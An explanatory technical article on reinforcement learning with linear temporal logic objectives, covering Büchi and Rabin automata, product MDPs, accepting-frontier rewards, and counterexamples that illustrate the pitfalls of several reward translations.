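# Reinforcement learning under temporal logic with Büchi acceptance: rewarding repeated goals, punishing danger and ending the episode

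## Asking a learning agent to avoid danger and keep returning to goals

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn more. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "never enter the red zone" or "keep coming back to the green zone". Since 2014, several research groups have combined the two. A person writes the rule as an LTL formula, and an algorithm derives the rewards from it, so nobody has to set them by hand.

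In *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023) trained a cart with a pole balanced on top. The cart runs on a track with a yellow region, a green region and some unsafe red stretches. It must keep visiting yellow and green forever without touching red or letting the pole fall. Expressing this task as rewards is much harder than describing it in words.

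### The learning problem

The usual mathematical model of an agent's surroundings is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability of landing in each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For the cart, a state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation, and an action is a push to one side. Each state also has a label, the set of basic facts that hold there. The label contains y if the cart is in the yellow region, g if it is in the green region, and u if it is on red or the pole has fallen.

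A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. After every step the agent receives a reward r, and the standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all future rewards with the later ones shrunk:

U(s) = E( r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … )

Here E is the average over all random outcomes, starting from state s. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, keeps the infinite sum finite and determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now, while at γ = 0.9 it counts for less than 0.003 per cent. Training usually runs in episodes, in which the agent starts from an initial state, acts for a while, and then returns to the start for another attempt.

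Q-learning is the most widely used algorithm for small problems of this kind. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a. The number is an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When a step leads from s to s′ and brings reward r, the algorithm changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + μ · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

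The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and μ is the learning rate, a number above 0 and at most 1. Suppose the current entry is 2, the step brought a reward of 1, the best entry in the new state is 3, and γ is 0.9. The new estimate is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With μ = 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way towards this estimate, to 2.17. This calculation does not use the transition probabilities, which is why researchers call the method model-free. Once the entries have settled, the agent takes the action with the highest entry in its current state, so its policy depends only on that state.

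### Reading the formula

An LTL formula is true or false of an infinite run, that is, of an endless sequence of labels. Two operators do most of the work. □φ means that φ holds at every moment from now on ("always"), and ◇φ means that φ holds now or at some later moment ("eventually"). Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate build both from a more basic operator, "until": ◇φ is short for "true until φ", and □φ is short for ¬◇¬φ, meaning that φ never fails. Many papers write G for □ and F for ◇. The cart's task is

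□◇y ∧ □◇g ∧ □¬u

or, read aloud, "always eventually yellow, and always eventually green, and always not red".

In the piece □◇y, ◇y is true at a given moment if the cart is in yellow or will get there later. The □ requires this at every moment of the run, so each visit to yellow must be followed by another. Swapping the symbols gives ◇□y, which would mean that from some moment on the cart stays in yellow for ever and cannot return to green. The formula □◇(y ∧ g) would require the cart to be in both regions at once, again and again, which is impossible when the regions do not overlap.

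The cart can visit yellow and green in any order, such as three visits to yellow followed by one to green, as long as it keeps returning to both. The formula also sets no deadline. A cart that takes ten steps to return to green, then a hundred, then a thousand, and so on without limit, still satisfies □◇g. A designer who wants to limit the delay has to add that to the task separately.

Formulas of this shape are common in the literature. In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) used one for an agent on a five-by-five grid that must keep returning to regions A and B forever while avoiding C. They call this repeated visiting a surveillance property, as in a patrol. *DeepLTL* (2024) uses the same kind of task, in which an agent must oscillate between blue and green while avoiding yellow.

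### What a finite run can settle

The parts of the formula differ in a way that affects training. □¬u is a safety property, which means that if a run violates it, the violation happens at a definite step and nothing the cart does afterwards can repair it. Formally, an unsafe prefix is a finite sequence of labels such that every infinite continuation of it violates the formula. A formula is a safety property if every run that violates it begins with an unsafe prefix. For □¬u, any finite sequence that contains u is an unsafe prefix.

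□◇y and □◇g are liveness properties. Whatever has happened so far, some continuation still satisfies them. A cart that has gone a million steps without seeing green has not violated □◇g, because it may turn round now and visit green for ever after. Nor would a million visits to green prove the formula true, because the cart might stop visiting tomorrow. (A plain ◇g is a liveness property too, but one visit to green settles it for good.)

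An observer who watches the labels can detect a violation of □¬u as soon as it happens. But because every training episode is finite, an episode can provide only evidence of progress on □◇y and □◇g, not show whether they hold.

No finite sequence of labels can violate a liveness property, but this claim ignores the layout of the track. If the cart has rolled into a ditch with no way out, it will never reach yellow again. The run will then violate the property, even though the labels so far could still be continued in a way that satisfies it. Someone with a full map of the MDP could tell, but a model-free learner doesn't have one.

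### Probability of success against quantity of reward

Each infinite run either satisfies the formula or fails it, and there is no partial credit. Because chance plays a role in where the cart goes, one policy can produce runs of both kinds. The satisfaction probability is the share that succeed:

Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E( 1 if the run satisfies φ, 0 if it does not )

where π is the policy and φ the formula. The objective is a policy for which this number is as high as possible. *SpecRLBench* (2026), a recent benchmark for learning from such formulas, defines an optimal policy in just this way. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate also want the value of the maximum itself, so that a user knows how far to trust the result.

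Success with probability one is slightly weaker than success on every run. On the grid of Sadigh and colleagues, the action "upper right" moves the agent right with probability 0.4 and up with probability 0.4, and leaves it in place with probability 0.2. No policy can rule out a run in which the agent stays in place forever, but that run has probability zero, and a policy exists that satisfies the formula with probability one. In harder environments, the highest achievable probability is below one, and the agent should get as close to it as it can.

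Maximising reward can favour a policy that is less likely to keep returning to goals safely. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this by comparing two policies. One is always safe and reaches a goal every ten steps. The other reaches a goal at every step in half of its runs and fails altogether in the rest. With one unit of reward per goal, the safe policy collects 100 units over a thousand steps and the risky one averages 500, so an agent that maximises reward will choose the risky one. Yet the safe policy has a satisfaction probability of 1 and the risky one has 0.5. Satisfaction doesn't depend on how often the rewards come, and discounting the goal rewards does not by itself remove the problem.

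Satisfaction probability ignores how often the agent returns to its goal, so it ranks a cart that sees green every ten steps level with one that sees green once a year. Few users would rank them equally, and this is a real drawback. But the measure suits tasks in which a breach of the rule should not be traded for a faster round trip, and there the designer doesn't have to decide how much a breach should count against speed, which is hard to do. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, recall an earlier remark about how difficult it is to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

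### Why the cart's position is not enough

Suppose a designer sets out to write the rewards by hand anyway, and lets them depend only on where the cart is. Shrink the track to five cells in a row: red, yellow, blank, green, red. The cart moves one cell left or right at each step. (A physical cart also has a speed, and its direction of travel can hint at which region it left last. The five cells strip that accident out.)

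A large enough negative reward on the red cells keeps the cart off them. Getting it to keep visiting both yellow and green is harder. Suppose the cart starts in the blank cell and earns a for entering yellow, b for entering green and c for entering blank. A trip to yellow and back is worth a + γc, and a trip to green and back is worth b + γc. Both trips take two steps and end where they began, so the return is a discounted sum of trip values. If a is larger than b, the best plan is to visit only yellow, and if b is larger, only green. If the two are equal, every sequence of trips earns the same return, including one that never visits green. So no choice of a, b and c makes visiting both regions strictly better than the better of the two plans that visit only one. Letting the reward depend on the move as well as the cell does not help, since each trip still has a fixed value.

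The policy has the same problem. A deterministic policy that depends only on position must always choose the same direction in the blank cell, so the cart cannot keep returning to both goals. Tossing a coin there would work, because the cart would visit both regions infinitely often with probability one. But a reward can make the coin toss optimal only if left and right are equally good, in which case always going left is also optimal and the agent has no reason to prefer the coin.

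Abel and colleagues prove more generally that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. If a reward makes all the acceptable policies optimal, the second action must be as good as the first in each state, so the forbidden policy is optimal too. They also point out that a suitable reward does exist for this example if the acceptable policies need only be near-optimal and better than the forbidden one. This weaker standard does not help on the five-cell track, because visiting both regions is never better than both of the one-sided plans.

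One extra bit of memory, recording which region to visit next, would be enough for the cart. The blank cell then becomes two states, "blank, yellow next" and "blank, green next", and the table can hold a different best action for each. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe the same fix for an office robot that earns its reward for reaching the office only if it has been to the coffee machine first. The robot's position on the grid cannot determine that reward alone, but it can when combined with the state of a small machine that tracks the task, and ordinary Q-learning then applies. The policy that Sadigh and colleagues learned for their grid can also take different actions in the same cell, depending on the state of the machine.

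For the cart, a person could add the bit by hand, but this soon becomes tedious with longer tasks. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2019) write in *Towards Verifiable and Safe Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that hand-crafting rewards for memory-dependent goals is often cumbersome, if it is possible at all. The alternative is to compile the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads the labels and records the relevant history in its state.

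Sadigh and colleagues took this route in 2014. They used a Rabin automaton, whose acceptance condition specifies which states to keep visiting forever and which to eventually stop visiting, and derived positive and negative rewards from that condition. Their guarantee covered only tasks that some policy can satisfy with probability one, and Hahn and colleagues later found counterexamples even among those tasks. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2018), in *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, switched to a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has a simpler acceptance condition, and aimed to maximize the probability of satisfying the task even when it cannot reach one. Hahn and colleagues made the same switch that year with a different reward. Both groups claim the first model-free method. Whether either claim holds depends partly on whether the 2014 algorithm, which estimates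 transition probabilities as it learns, counts as model-free.

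## Turning the formula into an automaton the agent can follow

The automaton compiled from the formula changes state as it reads the labels of a run. Because a run of the cart has no last step, the automaton accepts or rejects it according to which states the run keeps returning to.

### Acceptance by repeated visits

Hasanbeig and colleagues use a generalised Büchi automaton, which has five parts:

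- Q, a finite set of states
- q₀, the initial state
- Σ, the set of possible labels
- Δ, a rule that gives, for each state and label, the set of states that may come next
- F₁, …, F_f, the accepting sets, each of which is a set of states

Write inf(θ) for the states that an infinite run θ visits infinitely often. The automaton accepts a sequence of labels if it has a run θ on that sequence with

inf(θ) ∩ Fⱼ ≠ ∅ for every j from 1 to f.

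The run must return again and again to at least one state from each accepting set. A plain Büchi automaton has only one such set.

An automaton with four states, "neutral", "yellow", "green" and "sink", is enough for the cart's formula, □◇y ∧ □◇g ∧ □¬u. It starts in "neutral". From any of the first three states, a label containing u leads to "sink". Otherwise, a label with y leads to "yellow", a label with g leads to "green", and an empty label leads to "neutral". The two regions do not overlap, so y and g never occur together. From "sink", every label leads back to "sink". The accepting sets are F₁ = {yellow} and F₂ = {green}.

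As long as the cart avoids red, the run visits "yellow" infinitely often exactly when □◇y holds, and "green" infinitely often exactly when □◇g holds. The sink lies in neither accepting set and has no way out, so a single u rules out acceptance. Training methods differ in how they treat an agent that enters such a rejecting sink. Hasanbeig and colleagues also list four automaton states for the cart.

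This automaton classifies runs correctly, but it does not give the cart the memory it needs. On the five-cell track, the automaton is in "neutral" whenever the cart is in the blank cell, whichever region the cart has just left, so the agent still cannot tell the two situations apart. Hasanbeig and colleagues address this by keeping a list of the accepting sets that the run has yet to visit. They state that the list depends only on the current automaton state, but this is not true of every automaton. In this one, the goal still to be visited from "neutral" may be yellow or green.

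The other solution is to build the record into the states and use a plain Büchi automaton:

| Current state | Label has y | Label has g | Label is empty | Label has u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow next | green next | yellow next | yellow next | sink |
| green next | green next | yellow next (accepting) | green next | sink |
| sink | sink | sink | sink | sink |

The acceptance mark is now on a transition instead of a state, a convention that Hahn and colleagues use. A run that takes the marked transition infinitely often must visit both regions infinitely often. The fixed order does not restrict the cart. If it visits yellow three times and then green, the second and third visits to yellow leave the automaton's state unchanged.

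### Choices that depend on the future

Both of the cart's automata are deterministic, meaning that each state and label allow exactly one next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton can accept exactly the runs that satisfy ◇□y, "from some moment on, always yellow". An automaton that did would have to accept a run that is yellow at every step, so it would reach an accepting state at some point. If the next step were not yellow but every later step were, the run would still satisfy the formula, so the automaton would have to reach an accepting state again. Inserting another non-yellow step after each such visit produces a run that leaves yellow infinitely often and still visits accepting states infinitely often. The automaton would accept this run, although it violates ◇□y.

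A nondeterministic automaton avoids the problem by allowing several next states for the same label. It accepts a sequence of labels if at least one of the possible runs is accepting. Someone who could see the whole infinite sequence could pick out that run, but an agent has to choose each next state before it knows which labels will follow.

*Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example of this problem. Its automaton accepts every infinite sequence of the letters a and b, but the agent has to predict each letter before it arrives. The true satisfaction probability is 1, since every sequence belongs to the language. But when a fair coin produces the letters, an agent that follows this automaton succeeds with probability 0, because it would have to predict correctly forever.

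The states of a limit-deterministic automaton fall into two parts, an initial part Q_N and an accepting part Q_D. All the accepting sets lie in Q_D, each state there has exactly one successor for each label, and no transition leads back to Q_N. In the version that Hasanbeig and colleagues use, Q_N is deterministic too, so the only choice is when to jump from Q_N to Q_D and to which state. They call these jumps ε-transitions, and they read no label.

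### Jumps as extra actions

Suppose the cart can also stand still, and its task is ◇□y ∨ ◇□g, which means it must eventually settle in yellow or green for ever. The automaton starts in the state "undecided". Reading a label never moves it out of this state, but it can jump to "committed to yellow" or "committed to green". In "committed to yellow", it stays as long as each label contains y, and moves to the sink at the first label that does not. "Committed to green" works the same way with g. The single accepting set contains the two committed states.

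Each jump becomes an additional action for the agent. When the cart takes the action ε_yellow, its position does not change, and the automaton moves to "committed to yellow" with probability 1. Q-learning can estimate the value of this action just as it can for a push to the left. If the cart jumps and then leaves yellow, the automaton ends in the sink. If the cart never jumps, it also fails, because "undecided" is not accepting. The cart can wait any finite time before jumping, since the formula sets no deadline.

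The agent needs no foresight here because it can wait before jumping. The cart can roll into yellow, come to rest and only then jump. The choice then depends on what the cart can do from its present position, which the agent can learn, and not on the outcomes of future coin tosses.

Limit-determinism alone does not guarantee this. For example, an automaton could make the agent jump, before the first toss of a coin, to either a part that accepts only if the coin lands heads or a part that accepts only if it lands tails. This automaton is limit-deterministic and accepts every sequence, but the agent succeeds only half the time. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, note that the standard translations from LTL avoid this problem, though not every limit-deterministic automaton does.

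In their 2019 paper, Hahn and colleagues called the missing property "good for MDPs". An automaton has this property if, in every finite MDP, the best probability of acceptance an agent can achieve by making the automaton's choices as it goes equals the best probability of satisfying the task. Deterministic automata have it, and so do the limit-deterministic ones that the usual translations produce.

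The definition also covers automata that are not limit-deterministic, and some of these may be easier to learn with. One common construction starts from a nondeterministic Büchi automaton and has the agent pick, at the jump, a subset of the states the original could be in. The number of subsets can be exponential in the size of the original, and the agent cannot undo a wrong pick. Hahn and colleagues construct "slim" automata that never offer more than two successors. They also argue for automata that give the agent fewer chances to choose wrongly and let it correct wrong choices later, and report experiments that suggest this helps learning. Software that analyses a known model gains little from this because it can work backwards from the accepting states and find the right jump at once, whereas a learning agent has to try the jumps out.

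### Running the environment and the automaton together

The product combines the environment and the automaton into one MDP. Its states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state s and an automaton state q. If action a takes the environment from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), then it takes the product from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's next state after it reads the label of s′. The jumps are extra actions that change q and leave s unchanged.

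On the five-cell track, with the automaton from the table, a cart that starts in the blank cell can reach only four pairs outside the sink:

- (blank, yellow next), where the cart should go left
- (yellow, green next), where it should go right
- (blank, green next), where it should go right
- (green, yellow next), where it should go left

The automaton splits the blank cell just as a designer could have done by hand, so a policy that depends only on the current cell and automaton state can keep visiting both regions forever.

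The agent can follow this product without building it in advance. It stores the current automaton state, reads the label after each step and looks up the next state. Hasanbeig and colleagues call this running the product "on the fly". This method needs no transition probabilities, so the learning remains model-free.

The automaton can also grow as the run proceeds. Abate and colleagues use a translation in which each automaton state contains formulas describing what remains to be done, so a program can work out the next state from the current one and the new label. For ◇r, "eventually r", nothing remains once r has occurred. For □◇r, the remaining task never changes, because r must always occur again. The translation therefore tracks the inner goal ◇r in a second formula. Each time r occurs, this formula resets and the automaton signals acceptance.

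Combining the environment with the automaton can make some states unreachable from others. On the track, the cart can physically get from any cell to any other, so it could roll back to yellow after touching red. In the product, no action leads out of the sink. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that this is an obstacle for algorithms that learn in one unbroken run and rely on being able to reach any state from any other. Training in episodes avoids this problem by returning the cart to the start.

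### From endless repetition to reaching a safe loop

The formula concerns infinite behaviour, but in a finite product the problem reduces to reaching an accepting end component. An end component is a set of product states, together with some of the actions available in them. Those actions never lead outside the set, whatever their random outcomes, and the agent can use them to get from any state in the set to any other. An end component is accepting if it contains at least one element of every accepting set.

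Two facts about end components, which Hahn and colleagues take from earlier work on probabilistic verification, give the reduction. Once inside an end component, an agent can stay for ever and, with probability 1, visit every state in it infinitely often. So an agent that reaches an accepting one can satisfy the formula with probability 1 from there. Conversely, whatever policy the agent follows, its run eventually settles in some end component with probability 1. If that component is not accepting, the run fails. It follows that

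highest satisfaction probability = highest probability of reaching an accepting end component and staying there.

The four pairs on the five-cell track form an accepting end component if the cart uses only moves that keep it off red. The cart starts in this component, so the highest probability of satisfying the formula is 1.

If every move goes the wrong way with probability 0.1, the cart has a 10 per cent chance of sliding on to red each time it leaves yellow for green. The four pairs are then no longer an end component, because the cart can slip out of them. After twenty departures from yellow, the probability of having avoided red is at most 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and it approaches zero as the rounds continue. No policy satisfies the formula with positive probability, although a cart could complete many rounds before it failed. If the only danger were a slippery stretch that the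 cart had to cross once, with the same 10 per cent risk, the highest probability of satisfying the formula would be 0.9.

End components appear in the proofs that a reward leads to the right policy, where it is enough to show that maximising the reward also maximises the probability of settling in an accepting end component. A model-free learner does not compute end components itself, because it has no model of the product's transitions.

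### Why Büchi conditions replaced Rabin conditions

Sadigh and colleagues started from a Rabin automaton in 2014. The advantage is that a deterministic Rabin automaton exists for every LTL formula, including ◇□y, so the agent never has to choose between automaton transitions. But the acceptance condition is more complicated. It consists of pairs (B₁, G₁), …, (B_k, G_k), and a run is accepting if, for at least one pair i, it visits Bᵢ only finitely often and Gᵢ infinitely often.

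Sadigh and colleagues gave each pair its own reward function. For pair i, the agent loses R₋ when it visits Bᵢ, gains R₊ when it visits Gᵢ, and otherwise receives nothing. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every policy that maximises the discounted reward also satisfies the formula with probability 1, provided γ is close enough to 1 and R₋ is large enough compared with R₊.

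Hahn and colleagues refuted this in 2018 with a grid of two rows and two columns. The agent starts in one corner. In every cell it can rest, which keeps it where it is, or go, which takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The starting cell's neighbour in the row has the label g₀, its neighbour in the column has g₁, and the cell diagonally opposite has the label b, for bad. The task is

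(◇□g₀ ∨ ◇□g₁) ∧ □¬b,

that is, settle in either good cell and never touch the bad one. This is easy. The agent goes once, which takes it to one of the good cells, and then rests there for ever. It succeeds with probability 1.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for settling in g₀ and another for settling in g₁. Under the reward for the first pair, resting in g₁ counts as failure, so an agent that lands there does better to go again, even though it may hit b. Let x be the probability of reaching g₀ from the start. With probability p the agent gets there at once. With probability 1 − p it lands in g₁, from where it returns to the start with probability 1 − p and otherwise falls into b. Hence

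x = p + (1 − p)² x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p).

The same calculation for the second pair gives x = (1 − p) + p² x, so x = 1/(1 + p). At p = ½, each reward produces a policy that succeeds two times in three, even though the agent could complete the task every time. Raising the penalty does not help, because the agent already does all it can to reach the one cell that counts under that reward.

The mistake is to commit to a pair before the run begins, when the better choice depends on where chance takes the agent. A limit-deterministic automaton postpones the commitment. The agent goes once, sees which good cell it is in, and then takes the jump that matches. With only one Rabin pair there is nothing to choose between, and *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) gives a translation into discounted rewards for that case. (Hahn and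 colleagues have a second counterexample, about rewards that come too often. It affects Büchi automata as well, so changing the automaton does not cure it.)

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* that no reward in a broad class can fix the Rabin approach. The result covers translations in which the reward depends only on the automaton's transition and adjustable parameters such as the discount factor, with no further memory.

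Their argument can be illustrated with the task ◇□a ∨ ◇□b, "from some point on only a, or from some point on only b". A deterministic Rabin automaton can express this task with two states, which record the latest letter. Suppose the agent picks a or b at each step. Always picking a satisfies the task, and so does always picking b, so a faithful reward has to make both policies optimal. But with discounted or average reward, if both are optimal, then tossing a coin between them at every step is optimal too. The coin-tossing policy fails the task because it picks both letters infinitely often with probability 1. So no reward on this automaton can make the two successful policies optimal without making the coin-tossing policy optimal as well.

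The result does not rule out translations with extra memory. A limit-deterministic automaton adds some memory, because once the agent has jumped to the part for *a*, seeing *b* later leads to the sink. For rewards averaged over an infinite run, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) proves that memoryless rewards cannot preserve optimality in general, but rewards with finite memory can.

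Generalised Büchi automata also fail the 2022 test because, as in the blank cell, the best action depends on a goal that the automaton state does not record. Hasanbeig and colleagues' method therefore depends on its list of outstanding goals, and an agent that cannot see the list may lack what it needs to know to act well. Plain Büchi automata pass the test if they are good for MDPs. So do parity automata, which rank their states by priority, although Abate and colleagues consider the resulting rewards impractical.

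### How large the automaton gets

The size of the automaton affects how much the agent has to learn, because the Q-table needs an entry for every action in every reachable pair (s, q). Doubling the number of automaton states can double the size of the table.

Hasanbeig and colleagues cite a bound for LTL\GU, a fragment of LTL in which no "until" occurs inside an "always". The fragment treats ◇ as an operator of its own, so it includes □◇y but not □(a until b). For a formula of length n in this fragment, a limit-deterministic generalised Büchi automaton of size 2^O(n) exists, while a deterministic Rabin automaton can need 2^(2^O(n)) states. If we ignore the constants, these sizes are 32 and about four billion states at n = 5.

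For full LTL, the worst case is doubly exponential for both kinds of automaton. Hahn and colleagues show in the 2019 paper that no translation into Büchi automata that are good for MDPs can improve on this. Given such an automaton, a program can compute the highest probability of satisfying the formula in a known MDP in time polynomial in the size of the product. This computation is known to require doubly exponential time in the length of the formula, so building the automaton must take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

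None of this matters much in published experiments, because their formulas are short. Hasanbeig and colleagues used automata with 2 to 13 states, and Hahn and colleagues used ones with 1 to 25 in their 2018 experiments. The largest was for a task of collecting three types of coupon while incurring at most one of two types of penalty.

Hasanbeig and colleagues attribute the small size of their automata partly to the generalised acceptance condition. For a cart with k goals to revisit, a plain Büchi automaton that takes the goals in turn needs k states besides the sink. A generalised automaton with acceptance marks on its transitions needs a single state, whose loops carry the marks for the different goals. The learner then has to store the outstanding goals elsewhere, which offsets some of the saving.

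## Rewarding repeated visits to every goal

The simplest way to turn a Büchi condition into rewards is to give the agent a reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. With the cart's four-state automaton, the cart receives one unit for every step that ends in "yellow" or "green". This rule fails because the cart can collect the reward forever at one of the two regions.

Suppose the cart on the five-cell track can also stand still. If it parks in yellow, it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and at γ = 0.9 its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it travels back and forth between yellow and green, it spends every second step in the blank cell, and its return is only about 5.3. The agent therefore learns to park, which violates □◇g. Even if the cart cannot stand still, it can shuttle between yellow and the blank cell and earn exactly as much as it would by visiting both regions.

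### The accepting frontier

Hasanbeig and colleagues pay the agent only for goals that are still outstanding. Their algorithm keeps a list A, the accepting frontier, of the accepting sets that the run still has to visit in the current round. At the start, A contains all the sets F₁, …, F_f. When a step takes the automaton to state q′, the reward is

R = r_p if q′ belongs to a set in A, and 0 otherwise,

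where r_p is a positive constant. Only then does the algorithm update A. For each accepting set Fⱼ that contains q′, it applies one of two rules:

- If Fⱼ is the only set left in A, replace A with all the accepting sets except Fⱼ.
- Otherwise, take Fⱼ out of A. This changes nothing if Fⱼ has already gone.

If q′ lies in no accepting set, A stays as it is. (An automaton with a single accepting set is a special case. The first rule would leave A empty, so the definition keeps the set in A and every visit earns a reward.)

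Suppose the cart visits yellow twice, then green, yellow, green and green again. With r_p = 1, it earns the following rewards:

| Visit | A before | Reward | A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | F₁, F₂ | 1 | F₂ |
| yellow | F₂ | 0 | F₂ |
| green | F₂ | 1 | F₁ |
| yellow | F₁ | 1 | F₂ |
| green | F₂ | 1 | F₁ |
| green | F₁ | 0 | F₁ |

Steps in the blank cell earn no reward and leave A unchanged. A cart that parks in yellow earns one unit of reward on arrival and none afterwards.

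The reset leaves out the set that the run has just visited. Otherwise, a cart that completed a round in green could collect a second reward by staying there for one more step. With three or more goals, the last visit of one round also counts towards the next, which therefore needs one fewer visit. No goal is left out permanently, because the set missing from one round returns to A at the following reset.

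A run therefore earns infinitely many rewards exactly when it visits every accepting set infinitely often. Each reward removes at least one set from the list A, so the rewards can continue forever only if A is reset infinitely often, which requires the run to keep returning to every set. If the cart never sees green again, A eventually contains only F₂ and the rewards stop.

Hasanbeig and colleagues say that when no policy can satisfy the task, their method finds the policy closest to success, meaning one whose runs keep returning to as many different accepting sets as possible. The reward does not guarantee this. If a wall blocks the way to green, a cart that visits yellow once and then wanders the blank cells forever earns the same single unit of reward as a cart that keeps returning to yellow.

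### Logically constrained Q-learning

Hasanbeig and colleagues combine this reward with Q-learning on the product of the environment and the automaton. They call the result logically constrained Q-learning. It works as follows:

1. Translate the formula into a limit-deterministic generalised Büchi automaton. Fill the Q-table with arbitrary finite values and put every accepting set into A.
2. Start an episode with the environment in its initial state s₀ and the automaton in q₀.
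3. In the current pair (s, q), choose the action with the highest entry, apart from occasional random choices for the sake of exploration. The action can be a jump of the automaton.
4. Carry out the action, read the label of the new state s′ and look up the automaton's next state q′.
5. Give the reward r_p if q′ belongs to a set in A, and 0 otherwise.
6. Update A.
7. Update the table entry for action a in (s, q) by the usual Q-learning rule, with R as the reward and (s′, q′) as the new state.
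8. Continue from (s′, q′) at step 3 until the episode ends, then go back to step 2. Stop training when the table has settled.

The algorithm needs a rule for ending an episode. It also allows γ to differ between states, which affects how the agent weighs goals against danger.

As printed, the algorithm fills A only once, before the first episode. If an episode ends with only green left in A, the next one starts that way too, and the cart's first visit to yellow earns no reward. Refilling A in step 2 would make every episode start with the same set.

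Hasanbeig and colleagues add a small random number to every reward, including the zeros, but only when a neural network replaces the table. If all the weights in a network start out equal, they can stay equal throughout training, and the noise is meant to break that symmetry.

### Where the automaton state is not enough

The reward in step 5 depends on the frontier A, but the table in step 7 has entries only for s, q and the action. If the same pair (s, q) can occur with two different frontiers, the same move can earn a reward on one occasion and nothing on another, and the agent cannot tell the two occasions apart. Hasanbeig and colleagues claim in a proposition that A depends only on the current automaton state, which would rule this out.

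A corridor with three cells refutes the proposition. The left cell is yellow, the right cell is green, and the third is between them. The automaton has one state, "safe", besides the sink. A loop on "safe" carries the mark for F₁ when the label contains y, and another carries the mark for F₂ when it contains g. This automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the cart's formula. Yet whenever the cart is in the middle cell, the product is in the state (middle, safe), whichever end the cart has just come from. A deterministic policy must therefore always send the cart the same way from there, just as it had to in the blank cell when it could use only the cart's position. If the cart always goes left, it earns one unit of reward for its first visit to yellow and none after that.

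The cart may still visit both ends while it is learning. With an ordinary discount factor below 1, every trip to yellow that earns nothing lowers the entry for "left". Eventually the entry for "right" is higher, and the cart tries green. The problem shows when training stops and the cart follows the finished table, which has only one best direction for the middle cell.

Hasanbeig and colleagues allow a policy to choose at random between actions of equal value, and doing so in the middle cell would satisfy the task with probability 1. But this works only if the two estimated values are exactly equal, which is rare when they are learned from samples. *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) also uses an accepting frontier and looks for a deterministic policy on the product. It relies on a theorem that such policies are optimal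 in finite MDPs, which assumes that the reward depends only on the state, the action and chance. Here the reward also depends on the frontier, which is not part of the state.

The proof of the proposition contains an error, which the cart's formula illustrates. The accepting part of the automaton runs one small monitor for each "always" subformula. Hasanbeig and colleagues list each of these subformulas before any that contain it, and they assume that the automaton checks them off in this order. They argue that if the automaton returned to the same state with a different frontier, some later set would have been removed from the list early, so its subformula would have to lie inside an earlier one, which contradicts the ordering. But neither □◇y nor □◇g contains the other, so their order in the list is arbitrary, and the cart can remove either set first by driving to that region.

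Many experiments would not expose this mistake. On a circular track, a cart that always drives clockwise visits both regions forever without needing memory. On an open grid, the agent can take one route out and another back, so its position shows which goal comes next. Some automata also record the next goal in their states, like the one with "yellow next" and "green next". The method fails when trips to different goals pass through the same environment state with the same automaton state.

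### Adding the record of visits to the automaton

*Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) solves the problem by making the record part of the automaton state. Each state x of the original automaton becomes a set of states (x, v), where v is a memory vector with one bit for each accepting set Fⱼ. A transition in Fⱼ sets the j-th bit to 1. As soon as all the bits are 1, they reset to 0. The agent receives the reward r_p whenever it takes a transition in some Fⱼ whose bit was 0.

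In the corridor, the single state "safe" becomes three: (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The vector (1,1) never appears as a state because it immediately turns into (0,0). The cart can now learn to go right from the middle cell when the vector is (1,0) and left when it is (0,1). When the vector is (0,0), either direction works.

The full reset differs slightly from the frontier rule. For the visits yellow, yellow, green, yellow, green, green, the memory vector gives rewards of 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The fifth visit completes a round, so green earns a reward again on the sixth. After that, green would earn nothing until the cart had visited yellow again.

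Oura and colleagues prove that the new automaton accepts the same runs as the old one. If a run visits every accepting set infinitely often, the vector resets infinitely often, and between two resets the run makes a rewarded visit to each set. Conversely, every rewarded transition was already accepting in the original automaton, so the new one accepts no additional runs.

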